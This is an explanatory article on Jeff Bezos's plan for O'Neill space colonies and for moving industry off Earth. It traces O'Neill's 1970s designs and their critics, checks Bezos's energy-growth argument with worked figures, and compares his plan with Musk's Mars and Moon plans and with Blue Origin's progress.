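# Jeff Bezos's case for O'Neill colonies and for moving heavy industry off Earth

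## O'Neill's space colonies: the 1970s design and the first dispute over it

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and of the rocket company Blue Origin, wants to move heavy industry off Earth and to house as many as a trillion people in large rotating habitats in space. He got the idea for the habitats from Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist whose book *The High Frontier* (1976) he read at school. The engineering and economics behind his plans, and many of the objections to them, therefore date from the 1970s.

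O'Neill worked on particle accelerators. In 1969, while teaching first-year physics, he asked a seminar of six or eight of his strongest students whether the surface of a planet was really the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. The students looked up the Earth's land area, then calculated that a rotating pressure vessel made of ordinary materials could be up to several miles across. O'Neill explained to Stewart Brand, editor of the magazine *CoEvolution Quarterly*, that a planet needs an enormous mass to hold its air because gravity is very weak, while a metal shell holds air using the forces between atoms. A modest amount of material could therefore make a great deal of land. The first estimates gave room for more than a thousand times the Earth's land area.

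O'Neill considered the Moon and Mars worse places to settle because they would add little living area, their gravity is too weak, and settlers there would lose the constant sunlight of open space. He compared Earth to a hole 4,000 miles deep, and settlers on the Moon or Mars to an animal that climbs out, finds grass, flowers and sunshine, and then crawls to the bottom of another hole.

O'Neill spent about four years trying to publish his idea and getting rejected. He recalled that one referee for *Science* objected that nobody was thinking in this direction, so it had to be wrong. *Physics Today* published the idea in September 1974.

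### The cylinder

*The Colonization of Space* (O'Neill, 1974) described four sizes of what people now call an O'Neill colony, a free-floating habitat that rotates to imitate gravity and is made mainly of lunar or asteroid material. The largest, the O'Neill cylinder, is a pair of cylinders, each 32 km long and 6.4 km across, with people living on the inside of the curved walls.

The wall keeps forcing anyone standing on it round in a circle, and they feel this as weight pressing them outwards. This is spin gravity, and its strength is

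a = ω²R

where ω is the rotation rate in radians per second and R the radius. Earth weight (9.8 m/s²) at a radius of 3,200 m needs ω ≈ 0.055, or one turn every 113 seconds. The floor then moves at about 180 metres per second. Weight falls steadily with height and vanishes at the axis, which is why O'Neill expected residents to fly there by muscle power.

The strength of the steel limits the cylinder's size. The steel bands around the cylinder must hold in the air and support both the soil and their own weight. O'Neill calculated their thickness as pR/T, where p is the total outward pressure, R is the cylinder's radius and T is the stress the steel can safely bear. He took T from the steels of 1920s suspension bridges, about one billion newtons per square metre. Under Earth-like gravity, a steel hoop would reach that stress from its own weight alone at a radius of T/(ρg), or roughly 13 km,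 where ρ is the density of steel and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At a radius of 3.2 km, the bands' own weight uses only about a quarter of their strength. This is the most solid part of O'Neill's case, because the shell needs no new material.

The cylinders come in pairs so that their axes can keep pointing at the Sun as the colony orbits it. A single spinning cylinder would keep its axis fixed relative to the stars. O'Neill first asked how to push a gyroscope round, and only later asked how a rotating object could have no angular momentum. Two cylinders spinning in opposite directions have angular momenta that cancel, so a cable and a compression tower between them can turn the pair through the year with a steady force of some 1,200 tonnes and no thrusters.

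Inside the cylinder, three strips of land alternate with three strips of window. Outside each window, a long flat mirror of aluminium foil turns with the cylinder and reflects sunlight in. Residents tilt the mirrors to set the length of the day, which determines the temperature. The farms are in a separate ring of 72 small cylinders, each with its own climate and season. If pests got into one, the colonists could sterilise it with heat. A colleague of O'Neill's calculated that the air would take about 300 years to leak out through a broken window panel, so a break would not be an emergency.

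Each cylinder in O'Neill's largest pair has an inner surface of 2π × 3.2 × 32, or about 640 square kilometres. Windows take up half of that, so the pair has about 640 square kilometres of land in total. A million residents would get 640 square metres each, a density slightly above Houston's. O'Neill put the ecological limit at 20 million people, which would be more crowded than Manhattan. Brand, introducing the idea to his readers, offered a million inhabitants five acres each, about thirty times what the pair would provide.

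Shielding turned out to matter more than O'Neill's article suggested. He relied on the air, soil and steel of a full-size colony to stop cosmic rays. In the summer of 1975, a ten-week study at NASA's Ames centre and Stanford University worked out how to shield a first colony, which would be far smaller. The study's report, NASA's *Space Settlements* (1977), recommended a wheel-shaped tube, or torus, that would house 10,000 people and turn once a minute. Its chapter on alternatives, which the National Space Society keeps online, lists 150,000 tonnes of structure, 44,000 tonnes of air and 9.9 million tonnes of shield. That is about 1,000 tonnes per resident, nearly all of it inert rubble, for 67 square metres of space each. O'Neill's 1974 design for a first colony had needed 50 tonnes per resident.

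A shield this heavy would tear itself apart if it spun with the wheel. The study group therefore designed it to stay still, or nearly still, while the inhabited tube moved past at 87 metres per second, a metre or two away. The group thought this feasible in principle but did not study it in detail. *Space Settlement* (2017), a paper that reuses the study's figures, shows that a smaller version of the torus would weigh 155 times less if its residents needed no shield.

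### Lunar rock and a single product

Nobody could launch such masses from Earth, so O'Neill planned to get most of the material from the Moon. Sending a kilogram from there to the building site takes less than 5 per cent of the energy needed from Earth. The site was L5, a point on the Moon's orbit where a colony could hold its position with little effort. Of the first colony's 500,000 tonnes, 98 per cent would come from the Moon: aluminium, glass, soil, and oxygen to combine with hydrogen from Earth to make water.

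To move it, he proposed a mass driver, an electromagnetic track that throws material off the Moon without rockets. A bucket with superconducting coils carries a 9 kg load along about 10 km of track, accelerating at 288 m/s² until it reaches the lunar escape speed of 2.4 km per second. The bucket then brakes, the load flies on, and the next bucket follows a second later. Running one week in four for six years, the machine would deliver more than 300 times its mass of 1,500 tonnes, close to what the first colony needed.

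The colonists would support themselves financially with solar power satellites, which are very large solar collectors in high orbit that send energy to Earth as microwaves, day and night and through cloud. O'Neill estimated that a square metre of open space receives ten times as much sunlight in a year as a square metre of Arizona. About two thirds of the electricity would reach the grid, according to a diagram in Brand's collection. The NASA group looked for a different main export and found none.

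In an August 1977 interview, which appears in the National Space Society's *from Limits on Earth to Possibilities in Space*, O'Neill called the colony "a one-crop economy". Metal shipped down to Earth would compete with copper and steel at a dollar or two per kilogram. The same metal in high orbit was worth at least $70 a kilogram, because launching it from Earth would cost that much even on a rocket much cheaper than the Shuttle. Only a product for use in orbit could exploit the difference, and power was the only big one. If anyone found a cheaper source of energy, he said, "we're wiped out".

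O'Neill's 1974 schedule put 10,000 people in the first colony by 1988 and the full-size cylinders in place by 2008. The first colony would cost $30.7 billion in 1972 dollars, a little less than the Apollo programme. By 1977 the forecast date for the first colony had slipped to the mid-to-late 1990s, with a first power satellite expected in 1991.

The $30.7 billion estimate was too low because launches turned out to be far more expensive than O'Neill had assumed. More than half of the money was for transport, and he had trusted NASA's promises for the Space Shuttle. *The High Frontier* assumed a price of $10 million a flight. According to the biography of O'Neill on Knowledge (XXG), commercial customers paid a subsidised $38 million in 1981, and an accounting in 1985 put the full cost as high as $180 million. As energy prices fell in the early 1980s, funding for research on space solar power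 disappeared. Solar panels on the ground are now more than 99 per cent cheaper than in 1976, which is close to the outcome O'Neill had feared.

Congress never came near paying for a colony. In January 1976 O'Neill told a Senate subcommittee that he wanted up to $1 million for the coming year's research, according to the transcript in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS Hearings, 94th Congress January 1976* (1976). He had supporters in Congress. The Space Studies Institute's *SSI Newsletters* (1995) recount how Congressman Olin Teague introduced a resolution to "explore and assess" the resources of the high frontier, though such a resolution carries no money. William Proxmire, who chaired the Senate subcommittee in charge of NASA's budget, opposed the idea. After a television report on the colonies in 1977, he called it the best argument yet for cutting NASA to the bone and promised "not a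 penny for this nutty fantasy".

### The first critics

Brand presented the colonies enthusiastically in 1975, then paid well-known people $30 each for their opinions. He printed the answers in CoEvolution Quarterly's *Comments on O'Neill's Space Colonies* and collected them in the book *Space Colonies* (1977). The invited writers split almost evenly, with slightly more against. But among ordinary readers, 122 of the 170 who wrote in approved, nearly all of them college students by Brand's account.

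In a two-sentence response, Lewis Mumford, the historian of technology, dismissed space colony proposals as "technological disguises for infantile fantasies". The economist E. F. Schumacher offered to nominate 500 people to emigrate immediately and to give $1,000 to useful work for each one who left. In the National Space Society's *Debate A*, Steve Baer, an inventor of solar houses, pictures the project as order forms, carpets and bookkeepers, "a frontier for PhD's".

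Wendell Berry, a poet and farmer, made the argument against the colonies that has lasted. He wrote that O'Neill treated the energy crisis as a shortage and proposed to fetch more energy from somewhere else. Berry thought the problem was how people use energy, and that having more would make them behave worse: "humans are destructive in proportion to their supposition of abundance." He cited the American frontier as evidence, and thought O'Neill had inherited its optimism without noticing the ruin that came with it. He was not impressed that the plan kept passing technical review, because strip mining and fire-bombing had passed technical review too.

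This objection stands even if every number in the plan is right. O'Neill's answer, in a 1975 talk that Brand reprinted, was that a world of fixed resources would need tight global controls. He said he found it shocking how calmly some humane people accepted mass starvation or war on the way there. Neither he nor Berry had much evidence about whole societies, but Berry believed that people could learn restraint by choice in small communities, while O'Neill doubted that they would and wanted a way out that did not depend on it.

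Berry also objected to who would be in charge. He argued that a project costing $100 billion, the figure then in circulation, would enlarge the government and the corporations, even though O'Neill hoped for small, independent communities. Brand replied that colonists would take their energy and materials from no one else, and that the experiment endangered only the people taking part. In CoEvolution Quarterly's *The Debate Sharpens* (1976), Berry answered that taxpayers would pay for it, including the small farms and craft shops the magazine had always supported. He was right about who would pay, since O'Neill himself said that private investors would stay away until the technical risk was almost nil. Jesco von Puttkamer, a long-range planner at NASA, wrote in to say that the space frontier had its snake-oil salesmen, like the old one, and that the agency was not proposing any colony programme.

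The most detailed technical attack came from John Holt, better known for his books on schooling. He complained that O'Neill's side kept treating laboratory results as finished industries. The mass driver's aim depended on aligning its track as accurately as the Stanford particle accelerator, which sits underground and carries no load. Holt also calculated that a cylinder two miles across and eight miles long would need 64 million tons of shell, which the proposed plant, at 150 tons of aluminium a day, would take over 1,000 years to make. His mass estimate may have been low, since the NASA study gives 42 million tonnes for a cylinder little more than half as wide, holding air at half the pressure. O'Neill's schedule avoids such a long construction time only by assuming that the first colony works and that each colony builds another within six years, so that industry grows along with the habitats.

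O'Neill's pages in Brand's book come from speeches of January 1976 and are much more sober than the paintings of riverside lawns that had made the idea famous. He expected the early residents to be hard-working employees in something like an oil rig or a construction camp on the Alaska pipeline. "I'm for whatever works best," he said, and he expected any further detail of the designs to be wrong.

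### Closed life support

Several parts of the plan remain untested. No crew has lived under spin gravity for even a day, and nobody has built a mass driver on the Moon. But the largest gap is biological. A colony would have to turn its residents' waste back into air, water and food for decades without a failure, and O'Neill had little evidence to work from. He estimated that a hectare could feed 143 people by scaling up the results of one agronomist in the Philippines, citing *Reader's Digest* and the agronomist's own account. The microbiologist Lynn Margulis, who thought the colonies worth investment, warned that moving the right things to the right organisms at the right time was easy to say but might be "incredibly complex to realize".

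The best-known test since then is Biosphere 2, a sealed glasshouse of 1.27 hectares in Arizona. Eight people lived in it from September 1991 to September 1993. Over the first sixteen months, the oxygen in the air fell from 20.9 per cent to about 14.5 per cent, leaving as little oxygen to breathe as on a high mountain, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were consuming oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. The carbon dioxide they gave off should have made this apparent, but the geochemist Jeffrey Severinghaus and his colleagues found that bare concrete in the building had absorbed it. The crew grew about four fifths of their food on roughly 250 square metres of cropland each, compared with the 70 square metres per person that O'Neill had allowed.

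Smaller and simpler systems have done better. In 2017 and 2018, eight volunteers took turns living, four at a time, in Lunar Palace 1, a sealed laboratory at Beihang University in Beijing. They kept it running for 370 days, and the university reported that it recycled about 98 per cent of its materials. This is good evidence that a small base with attentive operators can work, but much weaker evidence for a landscape with rivers, forests and a million people.

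If closed farming failed, O'Neill's fallback was to feed the colonists dehydrated food from Earth, at about a pound a day each. Since a worker in orbit might produce 10 to 30 tonnes of goods a year, the trade would still be profitable. This is sensible for a work camp, but a million residents would need some 165,000 tonnes of food a year, or about 5,500 full Shuttle loads, and the Shuttle fleet flew only 135 times in thirty years.

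## Bezos's argument from energy, 1982 to May 2019

By the time Bezos left school in 1982, the research money for O'Neill's colonies was running out. He was first in a class of 689 at Miami Palmetto Senior High, and he told the local paper that he wanted to build space hotels, amusement parks, yachts and orbiting colonies for two or three million people. "The whole idea is to preserve the earth," he said. In his plan, everyone would eventually leave and the planet would become a huge national park. The Miami Herald's *Jeff Bezos is riding his own rocket*, which reprints that item, also reports that his girlfriend's father remembered him giving another reason, that something might strike the Earth, so people had better have a spaceship out there. Bezos now finds that "Plan B" argument unmotivating.

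At Princeton, Bezos's link with O'Neill was looser than people often suppose. He was president of the university's student space society in 1986, according to the National Space Society. O'Neill's widow, Tasha, said in 2018 that as far as she knew Bezos never took her husband's introductory class, and she doubted reports that he had regularly attended the seminars. The Space Review's *Bezos and humanity’s future beyond Earth*, which printed her remarks, adds that the two men seem never to have met. Bezos had, however, read O'Neill's book several times.

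Bezos founded Blue Origin in 2000 and for years said little about it. In 2016, at the Code Conference, a technology event in California, he proposed moving heavy industry into space and "rezoning" Earth for homes and light commerce (Nusca, 2016, *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos*). He had dropped the idea of emptying the planet and wanted Earth's population and energy use per person to keep growing.

He explained his reasoning in May 2018, when he accepted an award named after O'Neill and talked on stage with Alan Boyle of the news site GeekWire. He gave the fullest version on 9 May 2019 in Washington, in a talk that ended with the unveiling of a lunar lander. Blue Origin's *Going to space to benefit Earth (Full event replay)* (2019) is a video of the talk, and his collected writings, *Invent and Wander*, include an edited text of the energy argument.

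### The seven steps

1. Better lives have used more energy, even as machines became more efficient. A human body runs on about 100 watts, while a person in a rich country uses about 11,000 (Bezos said 97 and 10,000 in the 2019 talk). In the text that Fast Company published, he says that an hour of artificial light cost 84 hours of work two centuries ago and costs 1.5 seconds now. Flying one person across the United States took 109 gallons of fuel half a century ago and takes 24 today. People responded by lighting more rooms and taking more flights.
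2. The world's energy use grows by about 3 per cent a year. Solar cells covering Nevada could meet today's demand, but in a couple of hundred years they would have to cover the whole Earth. In a 2018 interview with Business Insider, Bezos called this "the real energy crisis".
3. If people stay on Earth, the result is "stasis and rationing". He told SpaceNews (2019) that stasis would mean population control combined with energy rationing.
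4. The solar system could support a trillion people, who would include "a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins".
5. Other planets are too small and too far away. In remarks that GeekWire transcribed, Bezos puts the extra room at "a doubling at best", and points out that a round trip to Mars takes years and that the signal delay rules out live conversation. People should therefore live in O'Neill colonies near Earth, with a million or more in each.
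6. Heavy industry then leaves Earth, which keeps homes and light industry.
7. The present generation only has to build the "road to space", meaning cheap launches and a way to use materials found there. Bezos compares this to the postal service and credit cards, which already existed when he started Amazon. As for the colonies, he told the schoolchildren in the front rows that they and their children would build them, according to The Space Review's *Blue Moon and the infrastructure of space settlement* (2019).

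### Checking the sums

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts). Averaged over day and night, all seasons and the whole globe, about 186 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of the surface. If cells covered all 510 million square kilometres, oceans included, and turned a fifth of that light into electricity, they would supply

5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² × 186 W/m² × 0.2 ≈ 19,000 terawatts

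or about 950 times what people use today. If energy use grows by a fraction g each year, it reaches N times today's level after t years, where

t = ln N / ln(1 + g)

At 3 per cent annual growth, a 950-fold increase takes about 230 years, so Bezos's calculation is correct. His claim about Nevada is a little optimistic, because by the same method the state's desert sunlight would yield about 14 terawatts.

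| Level of energy use | Multiple of today's | Years at 3% | Years at 2% | Years at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion people at 11,000 watts each | 550 | 215 | 320 | 425 |
| Solar cells over the whole Earth | 950 | 230 | 345 | 460 |
| The Sun's entire output | 19 trillion | 1,035 | 1,545 | 2,055 |

The same formula shows why Bezos has no interest in settling planets. The Moon and Mars together have about 1.2 times Earth's land area, so settling both would roughly double the available land. At 3 per cent annual growth, demand would double in 23 years and use up the added land.

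Bezos's own remedy does much better, at least at first. A trillion people would need about 40 million square kilometres of solar collectors in open space, slightly more than the Moon's surface area, and would use one part in 35 billion of the Sun's output. The asteroid belt also has enough rock. NASA's 1975 design requires 1,000 tonnes per resident, including the shield, so colonies for a trillion people would use about a three-thousandth of the belt's mass. The pace of building is harder to believe, because finishing a million colonies in 215 years would mean building about 13 a day, starting now.

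But energy use growing at 3 per cent a year would not level off when the population reached a trillion. It would equal the Sun's entire output in about 1,035 years, 800 years after reaching the point where solar cells would have to cover the Earth. Bezos told his audience that the solar system offers unlimited resources "for all practical purposes". Eight more centuries of growth may be enough to justify that phrase, but growth in energy use would still end under his plan. The choice he offers between growth and stasis is therefore a choice about how large civilisation should be when it stops growing.

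### Zoning Earth

Bezos expects heavy industry to start leaving Earth within decades, or perhaps a century. The attraction for industry is that space has sunlight at all hours. At first, people in space would get bulk materials there and import small, intricate goods, which he calls "vitamins", from Earth. Computer chips are one example. Later, factories in space would make the chips and send them to Earth, a switch he calls the Great Inversion.

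This could work for chips, which are worth a lot per kilogram, but it is much less plausible for steel. The world makes almost two billion tonnes of steel a year, and O'Neill himself had ruled out selling metal to Earth because it was too cheap there. A tonne of steel falling from the distance of the Moon would also release about 60 gigajoules of heat in the atmosphere, around three times the energy a steelworks uses to make it. Steel and cement production, two of the dirtiest industries, would have to stay on Earth unless people there stop needing so much new steel and cement.

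Zoning also does little about the energy limit. Industry of every kind uses somewhat under two fifths of the world's energy. If every factory left tomorrow and all other energy use on Earth kept growing at 3 per cent a year, the total would return to today's level in about 16 years. Energy use by homes, transport and light industry on Earth would therefore have to stop growing too. "There will be some restrictions here," Bezos told Boyle. The people who stayed would live under something like the stasis he warns against, though they could buy goods from space and would be free to leave.

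### Slower growth and fewer births

The growth rate is the weakest number in the argument. Bezos says that energy use has grown at 3 per cent a year for centuries, which is nearly true of the United States. *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), by the physicist Tom Murphy on his blog Do the Math, puts US growth at 2.9 per cent a year since 1650, but settlers were spreading across the continent for much of that time. Worldwide, energy use including firewood has risen about thirtyfold since 1800, or roughly 1.5 per cent a year, although 3 per cent fits the second half of the twentieth century. The International Energy Agency puts growth at 1.3 per cent a year from 2013 to 2023 and 2.2 per cent in 2024. At 1.5 per cent, the solar cells would take 460 years to cover the Earth instead of 230.

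Energy use per person has fallen in some rich countries. Americans used about 12,000 watts each in the late 1970s and use a little over 9,000 now. Germans and Japanese use a little over 4,000, and they live longer. These figures leave out the fuel burned abroad to make imported goods, but it is still hard to argue from them that a better life always needs more energy. Bezos can fairly reply that most people use far less than 11,000 watts, with a world average of about 2,400, and that freezing energy use today would keep them poor. That is a good reason to expect energy use to double a few more times, but his argument needs about ten doublings.

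Population is a bigger problem for Bezos's argument. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then slowly decline. A trillion people is about 120 times today's population, and reaching it would take some 480 years at 1 per cent growth a year, which is faster than today's rate. Bezos was still hoping for a trillion in a podcast interview that Fortune (2023) reported. He explains where that many people could live, but he never explains why so many would be born.

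Most rich countries now have too few births to replace their populations, even though they have far more energy per person than any frontier farm had. Cheap land and energy might still raise birth rates. American women had about seven children each in 1800, when land was plentiful. Population projections beyond 2100 are guesswork.

If the population levels off at ten billion, each person would have to use 1.9 million watts before the solar cells covered the Earth. That is about 170 times the 11,000 watts Bezos gives for the rich world, and roughly the power of a diesel locomotive running day and night. It is hard to imagine a use for that much power, although someone in 1800 would have struggled to find uses for 11,000 watts.

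As Gizmodo remarked, Bezos never really explained the line about Mozarts and Einsteins. He seems to have assumed one of each for every billion people alive, which would mean there should be eight Einsteins today. If some of them have been missed because they never got a decent education, improving schools would be a faster way to find them than building a million space colonies.

### Waste heat and asteroid iron

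Murphy's best-known argument is that energy use on Earth cannot keep growing, even with sources other than solar cells, such as fusion. He set it out on his blog, Do the Math, in 2011 and published a version in *Nature Physics* in 2022, which he announced in the post *Limits to Economic Growth*. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature.

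Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, and human energy use adds about 0.04. The total would have to rise by a factor of (373/288)⁴, or about 2.8, to heat the average surface from 288 kelvin to 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water. The extra 435 watts per square metre is about 11,000 times present energy use. Growth of 2.3 per cent a year, which multiplies energy use tenfold each century, would reach that level in about 400 years. Murphy gave the same figure in 2012, in a passage quoted on the discussion page *Energy and Human Ambitions on a Finite Planet* (2022). At Bezos's 3 per cent, it would take about 315 years.

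Murphy does not expect this to happen. According to his university, UC San Diego, he made the calculation to show that past growth cannot continue indefinitely. Waste heat would cause trouble long before the boiling point. At about 70 times present energy use, which 3 per cent annual growth would reach in some 145 years, it would warm the planet about as strongly as all human influences on the climate did by 2019.

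This partly supports Bezos's case. Ground-based solar cells mostly avoid the problem because they catch sunlight that would have warmed the surface anyway, but fusion does not, and neither do O'Neill's power satellites, which would bring extra energy down to Earth. If energy use is to keep growing, the people and machines that use it have to go elsewhere, as Bezos proposes. Murphy concludes instead that the era of unrestrained growth in energy use will be short compared with the life of civilisation.

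Even beyond Earth, compound growth would use up materials surprisingly fast. In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, Elvis and Milligan (2019) worked this out for iron. Even an eighth of the asteroid belt's iron is more than a million times Earth's known reserves. But a million is only about 20 doublings, and iron production has doubled roughly every 20 years since 1800, a growth rate of 3.5 per cent a year. A space economy growing that fast would use an eighth of the belt's iron in 400 years and the rest in another 60. The Kuiper Belt, the icy bodies beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material and would add about 60 years. The far more distant Oort cloud of comets would add about 80 more.

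Martin Elvis and Tony Milligan propose that humanity use no more than an eighth of the solar system's exploitable material for as long as growth remains exponential. At that point, three more doublings would exhaust the supply, leaving a few decades to change course. They accept that recycling would delay exhaustion, since iron, unlike energy, can be reused, but note that residents would object to recycling a colony they depend on for air. Their rule would not stop Bezos from housing a trillion people, because the colonies need only a small fraction of the asteroid belt. It would conflict with his plan only if growth continued beyond that population.

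### Whether a steady economy needs rationing

The economy could keep growing after energy use levels off if people spent more of their money on things that take little energy, such as better software, medicine or music. Many economists expect this. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025), a paper from the University of Chicago, describes a long dispute in which natural scientists mostly stress finite resources, while economists reply that rising productivity and substitution can relax those limits. Murphy objects that if the economy grew forever on a fixed supply of energy, energy would become such a small share of spending that one person could afford to buy all of it. He considers this absurd and concludes that economic growth must eventually end too.

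Even if Bezos is right, a fixed energy supply would not necessarily lead to rationing, at least in the sense of an authority handing out allowances. Prices could decide who gets energy, as they decide who gets Manhattan's fixed amount of land. That can be very hard on the poor, so such a society would have bitter arguments about fairness. Their intensity would depend largely on how much energy there was to share.

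Bezos's figures weaken his case on that point. Giving ten billion people 11,000 watts each would take 110 terawatts, five and a half times what the world uses now. Solar cells could supply it from about three million square kilometres, roughly the area of India and 2 per cent of the world's land. Building that much solar capacity and storage would be an enormous job, but a far smaller one than building a million colonies. Everyone would then have more energy than the average American uses today. Population control would not be necessary either, because more than half of all countries already have too few births to replace their populations.

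## The dispute with Musk over risk, and Blue Origin's work since 2019

Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002, has a different reason for wanting people to leave Earth. In *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* (2017), he argued that if humanity stays on one planet, something will eventually wipe it out, though he had no particular disaster in mind. He proposed a self-sustaining settlement on Mars that would survive even if supplies from Earth stopped for good. He estimated that it would need about a million people, which would take 10,000 voyages with 100 passengers each.

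Bezos dislikes this "Plan B" motive. In early 2019 he told an audience in New York that probes had visited every planet in the solar system and that Earth was easily the best. He suggested that friends who wanted to live on Mars first try a year on the summit of Everest, since it is far more pleasant than Mars. In 2018 he had said that staying on Earth would lead to stasis but "not necessarily extinction", since people could defend the planet. He still thought people would have to leave. "It's going to make this planet better," he said in May 2018 (Marinova, 2018, *Inside Billionaire Jeff Bezos’ Plans to Colonize the Moon*).

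### What each plan would protect against

The value of a second home depends on which disasters are likely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made careful guesses at the chance that various dangers would destroy humanity, or permanently ruin its prospects, within a century. He gave asteroids and comets one chance in a million, nuclear war and climate change one in a thousand each, and engineered pandemics one in thirty. His highest figure, one in ten, was for artificial intelligence that people fail to control. Distance is a poor defence against that danger because software can travel by radio.

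The evidence on asteroids supports Bezos. Astronomers have found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, and none of those is on course to hit Earth in the next century. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Even after an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, Earth would have breathable air, oceans and full gravity, so a deep shelter stocked with food would protect people more cheaply than a city on Mars.

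Musk's plan would help most in a pandemic. The voyage to Mars takes about six months, so infected passengers would usually fall ill before they arrived. O'Neill colonies near Earth would be days away and would have to stop admitting travelers early. Distance would also help Mars survive a nuclear war on Earth, whereas a thin-walled colony near the Moon would be an easy target. Settlements might also fight wars of their own.

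Bezos's plan directly addresses only one danger, slow environmental damage, by removing some of its causes. Musk's plan would do almost nothing about it, because a million people on Mars would be about one in 8,000 of those alive today, and everyone else would still live with the damage.

Neither kind of settlement would do much to protect humanity while it depends on Earth. If a catastrophe stopped the chips and other "vitamins" that Bezos expects early colonies to import, the machines that clean the air and water would fail as spare parts ran out, and the colonists would die a few years after the people on Earth. A Mars city would have the same problem. Making advanced chips takes thousands of specialised suppliers, and nobody has shown that a million people could replace those suppliers and run every other industry they need.

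In the very long run, Bezos's plan might protect humanity better than Musk's, because a million colonies that could each survive alone would be much harder to wipe out than a single city. But that safety would arrive centuries from now, and Ord's estimates suggest that the risk over the next hundred years is significant.

### Building in the middle of the Atlantic

Two weeks after Bezos's May 2019 talk, Musk posted that the colonies made no sense. He wrote that expanding one would require hauling vast amounts of mass from planets, moons or asteroids, which he compared to "trying to build the USA in the middle of the Atlantic Ocean". A settlement on Mars would already have ground to build on.

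The energy needed to haul the mass is easy to check. Ignoring air resistance, the energy that a kilogram needs to escape a planet or moon is

E = v²/2

where v is the escape speed. For Earth, v is 11.2 km per second and E is about 63 megajoules. For the Moon, v is 2.4 km per second and E is about 2.8 megajoules, or 22 times less. Bezos puts the saving at 28 times, as Davies and Hajdari (2026), in *Jeff Bezos at VivaTech*, report. His figure is reasonable if it includes the extra effort a rocket needs to climb through Earth's air and against its gravity.

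Energy is no obstacle to building a colony if the material comes from the Moon. NASA's 1975 design required 1,000 tonnes per resident. Lifting that mass off the Moon would take 2.8 trillion joules, about as much energy as a person in a rich country uses in eight years. Lifting it from Earth would take as much as that person uses in 180 years.

The amount of material to be moved is a much bigger obstacle. At 9 kg a second, O'Neill's mass driver would deliver 284,000 tonnes if it ran nonstop for a year, enough for 284 residents. A colony of a million would need 3,500 of them running for a year. So far, people and probes have brought less than 400 kg of rock back from the Moon.

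Musk's comparison fairly describes the labour, but it does not show that the job is impossible. Rich countries already have roughly 300 tonnes of buildings, roads and other structures per person, built over generations. A rotating colony would need more mass than a settlement on Mars, but it could give children their full Earth weight. Gravity on Mars is 38 per cent of Earth's, and nobody knows whether children could grow up healthy there.

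Asteroids contain plenty of material, but moving it is slow and expensive. Eros, a near-Earth asteroid about 34 km long, has a mass of nearly 7 trillion tonnes, enough for almost 7 billion residents. In 2012 a study group at the Keck Institute for Space Studies in California estimated that bringing a 500-tonne asteroid, half of one resident's share, into orbit around the Moon would take six to ten years and cost $2.6 billion. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission, which cost more than a billion dollars, returned 121.6 grams of asteroid in 2023. Until moving rock gets enormously cheaper, the builders would have to rely on the Moon or put the colonies close to the asteroids, much farther from Earth than Bezos wants.

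### The Moon and computers in orbit

In January 2025 Musk called the Moon "a distraction" and said SpaceX was going straight to Mars. On 8 February 2026 he announced that SpaceX had already shifted its focus to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon. He thought the lunar city might take less than ten years, compared with more than twenty for one on Mars. Ships can leave for the Moon every ten days or so, but for Mars only every 26 months. He still planned to start on the Mars city in five to seven years.

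Bezos had been giving the same reasons for years. In June 2026, at the VivaTech technology conference in Paris, he said he was "excited" that others in the industry were now putting the Moon first, according to Stocktwits. He has also moved a little closer to Musk's position. "We will build colonies on Mars and so on," he said at the conference, although he once saw little value in gaining two planets' worth of extra land.

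Switching from Mars to the Moon makes Musk's plan faster but weakens it as insurance against a catastrophe on Earth. The Moon has very little carbon or nitrogen, which crops need in large amounts, so a lunar city would be harder to sustain without supplies from Earth than a Martian one.

The two companies also agree on their first product, the orbital data centre, which is a group of solar-powered computers in orbit. In early 2026 SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, and asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Blue Origin applied for up to 51,600 in its Project Sunrise constellation. Maddyness (2026) describes Terafab, a Musk project with more than $55 billion of planned investment, meant to supply chips for a terawatt of computing in space.

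Computing fits O'Neill's economics better than the power satellites he counted on. Its results weigh nothing, so a laser or radio link can deliver them. In *Jeff Bezos Makes Shocking AI Prediction and the Future of Jobs* (2026), a clip of the Paris talk, Bezos imagines factories in space eventually making the chips too, with the answers "beamed back to us here".

But the savings are small so far. Bezos told CNBC (2026) on 20 May that energy usually makes up less than 15 per cent of the total cost of a data centre on the ground. Free sunlight can therefore save no more than that. He said energy would have to become a bigger share of the cost, and launches would have to become about ten times cheaper.

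By a rough estimate, orbital data centres need much cheaper launches to save money. On Earth, a kilowatt of computing uses about 44,000 kilowatt-hours in five years, which costs around $3,000 at 7 cents each. If the computers, solar panels and radiators weigh 20 kg per kilowatt, launching them costs $30,000 at $1,500 per kilogram, near the bottom of today's launch prices. A tenfold cut would bring that down to $3,000, which only matches the electricity bill and doesn't cover the panels or repairs, which would be difficult in orbit. Bezos called Musk's timetable of two or three years "probably a little ambitious", though he was sure that orbital data centres would come.

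Both men also eventually want to make the equipment on the Moon. Bezos told CNBC that factories there could make solar cells and "fling them into space in various ways". When Musk announced the xAI merger, he proposed lunar factories that would launch satellites with an electromagnetic mass driver. O'Neill had proposed the same method for hauling material to build colonies, an undertaking Musk had mocked seven years before the merger.

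### What Blue Origin has built

Everything Blue Origin plans beyond Earth depends on New Glenn, a rocket designed to carry 45 tonnes to low orbit and to land its first stage, the booster, on a ship for reuse. Albon (2025) reported in *Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket debuts* that it first flew in January 2025, carrying a payload for the Pentagon. The rocket reached orbit but lost its booster. On the second flight, on 13 November 2025, it sent two small NASA probes on their way to Mars and landed the booster. The third flight, in April 2026, reused that booster but left a communications satellite in an orbit too low to be useful.

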